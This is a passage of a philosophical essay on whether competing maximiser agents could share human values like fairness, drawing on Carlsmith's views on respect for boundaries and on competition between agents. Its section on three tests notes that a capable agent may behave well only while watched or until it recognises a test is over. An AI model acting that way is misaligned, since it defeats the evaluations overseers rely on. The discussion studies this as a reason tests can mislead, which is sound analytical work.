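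### Respect without shared goals

Carlsmith offers a reason to think that norms between unlike agents could be human values even if the agents never come to share a goal. He argues that much of human ethics and politics is about how to treat people who want different things. Liberal societies allow their members to have different aims, but expect them to respect one another's boundaries, such as their bodies, property and private lives, and to deal with each other on terms both sides accept.

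Carlsmith separates the fear that paperclip maximisers will kill people and take their property from the fear that they will use most of the universe's resources for something worthless. He imagines a law-abiding sect of paperclip lovers that becomes richer and more powerful than everyone else entirely honestly. Its members leave other people secure, with plenty of space, and turn most of the galaxies into paperclips. Carlsmith would consider this a catastrophic waste, but he thinks it is much more like losing a race to settle empty land than like being invaded.

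The same respect would restrain humans. Carlsmith thinks that someone who woke up in a peaceful civilisation of paperclip makers, with the power to take it over, should mostly leave it alone. An agent that simply maximised joy or beauty would lack this restraint. In Carlsmith's view, a strict utilitarian with enough power would resemble a paperclip maximiser in this way, because the atoms in people's bodies could produce more pleasure in some other form.

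If Carlsmith is right, two maximisers can share an important human value without caring about each other's products, but only if they respect each other for more than practical reasons. The paperclip maximiser in the metal treaty has only practical reasons. It keeps to its half because the staple maximiser can ensure that taking more would leave it with fewer paperclips, and it would take everything if the staple maximiser's defences failed.

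A defender could answer that liberal societies do not inspect people's motives either. A citizen who refrains from stealing only because she fears prison has broken no law, and her neighbours can live with her safely as long as the police do their job. Meeting the same minimal standard makes the maximisers like law-abiding citizens in their conduct, but it does not give them the attitude that Carlsmith thinks should restrain a person strong enough to ignore the police.

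Even sincere respect for boundaries would be only part of what people value. Carlsmith warns that agents could obey the law and respect property in a future where love, joy, beauty and perhaps consciousness had vanished.

### Three tests

One could test whether an agent values fairness or only uses it as a strategy by looking at how it behaves when nobody is watching, how it treats those who can neither help nor harm it, and what it does once fairness no longer benefits it. Four kinds of agent would give different results.

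| Agent | When unobserved | Towards the powerless | After the incentive has gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculates each time | Cheats if it pays | Exploits them if it pays | Stops at once |
| Has a useful habit | Usually keeps its word | Depends on the habit | Stops when it notices |
| Values keeping promises | Keeps its word | Keeps any promises to them | Keeps its word |
| Cares about others | Treats them well | Helps them | Goes on caring |

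The last two differ in how they treat the powerless. An agent that values keeping promises will honour a promise to a helpless person, but that value gives it no reason to help someone it has promised nothing. It could therefore have human values in the sense of following norms such as honesty, but not in the sense of caring about others.

Each test can mislead. An agent that suspects a hidden camera will behave as if somebody were watching, and a very capable one may recognise a test and behave well until it is over. An agent may treat the powerless well to impress judges, like the maximiser that spares the rocks. A habit can outlast the incentive behind it, so it might look like a value in a short test. The tests are more convincing together, particularly if the agent has a lot to gain by behaving badly and good reason to believe nobody will ever find out.

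Concern for the powerless is a human value, but people apply it unevenly. One commenter on Millidge's talk suggested that competition had produced goodness mainly among humans of similar power, and found the human treatment of other species discouraging. A maximiser that exploited weaker agents would therefore sometimes be acting as humans do. But many people help strangers or animals that can never repay them, while the treaty gives a maximiser no reason to do so.

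### Which would last

Agents that value fairness may have to compete with agents that merely find it useful. At first sight, this need not put them at a disadvantage, because an agent with good values could gather resources the same way as its rivals and differ only in how it finally used them. People who study the long-term future call this the strategy-stealing assumption. For example, a utilitarian and a paperclip maximiser might build the same mines and fleets, but the utilitarian would eventually use them to make happy minds and the maximiser would use them to make paperclips.

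The assumption is less plausible for an agent that values how it behaves as well as what it produces. It cannot copy a profitable fraud without giving up its honesty, and it may have to spend resources protecting vulnerable people whom its rivals ignore. If these scruples slow its growth so that an initially equal rival gains 0.1% a year in resources relative to it, the rival will have about 2.7 times as much after 1,000 years and about 22,000 times as much after 10,000.

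Some competition hurts everyone involved. In an arms race, for example, all sides would be better off with fewer weapons, so they have a reason to agree on limits. But an agreement may be impossible with an agent that values growth for its own sake. It might burn up a whole galaxy to reach the next one slightly sooner. Even a paperclip maximiser would object to this, because it wastes metal that could be made into paperclips. Other agents could try to prevent such agents from arising or becoming powerful. This would require a great deal of control over what anyone could build, and whoever held that control might abuse it.

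Fairness can also be an advantage. Carlsmith points out that tolerant societies attract people, and that many European scientists, including Germans, worked on the American atomic bomb rather than for the Nazis. If partners could recognise an agent that valued honesty, and their trust increased its relative growth by 0.2% a year, the gain would outweigh the 0.1% it lost through its scruples. A calculating rival could imitate the honest agent's behaviour, but it would not get the same benefit if partners could see from its goal that it would cheat them when it was safe.

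These advantages depend mostly on agents having comparable power and being able to choose their partners. Under those conditions, competition could favour agents that value keeping their word, at least to those whose trust is useful. It would favour concern for agents that have nothing to offer much less. That concern, like love and beauty, might last only if agents that already cared about it had enough power to protect it.
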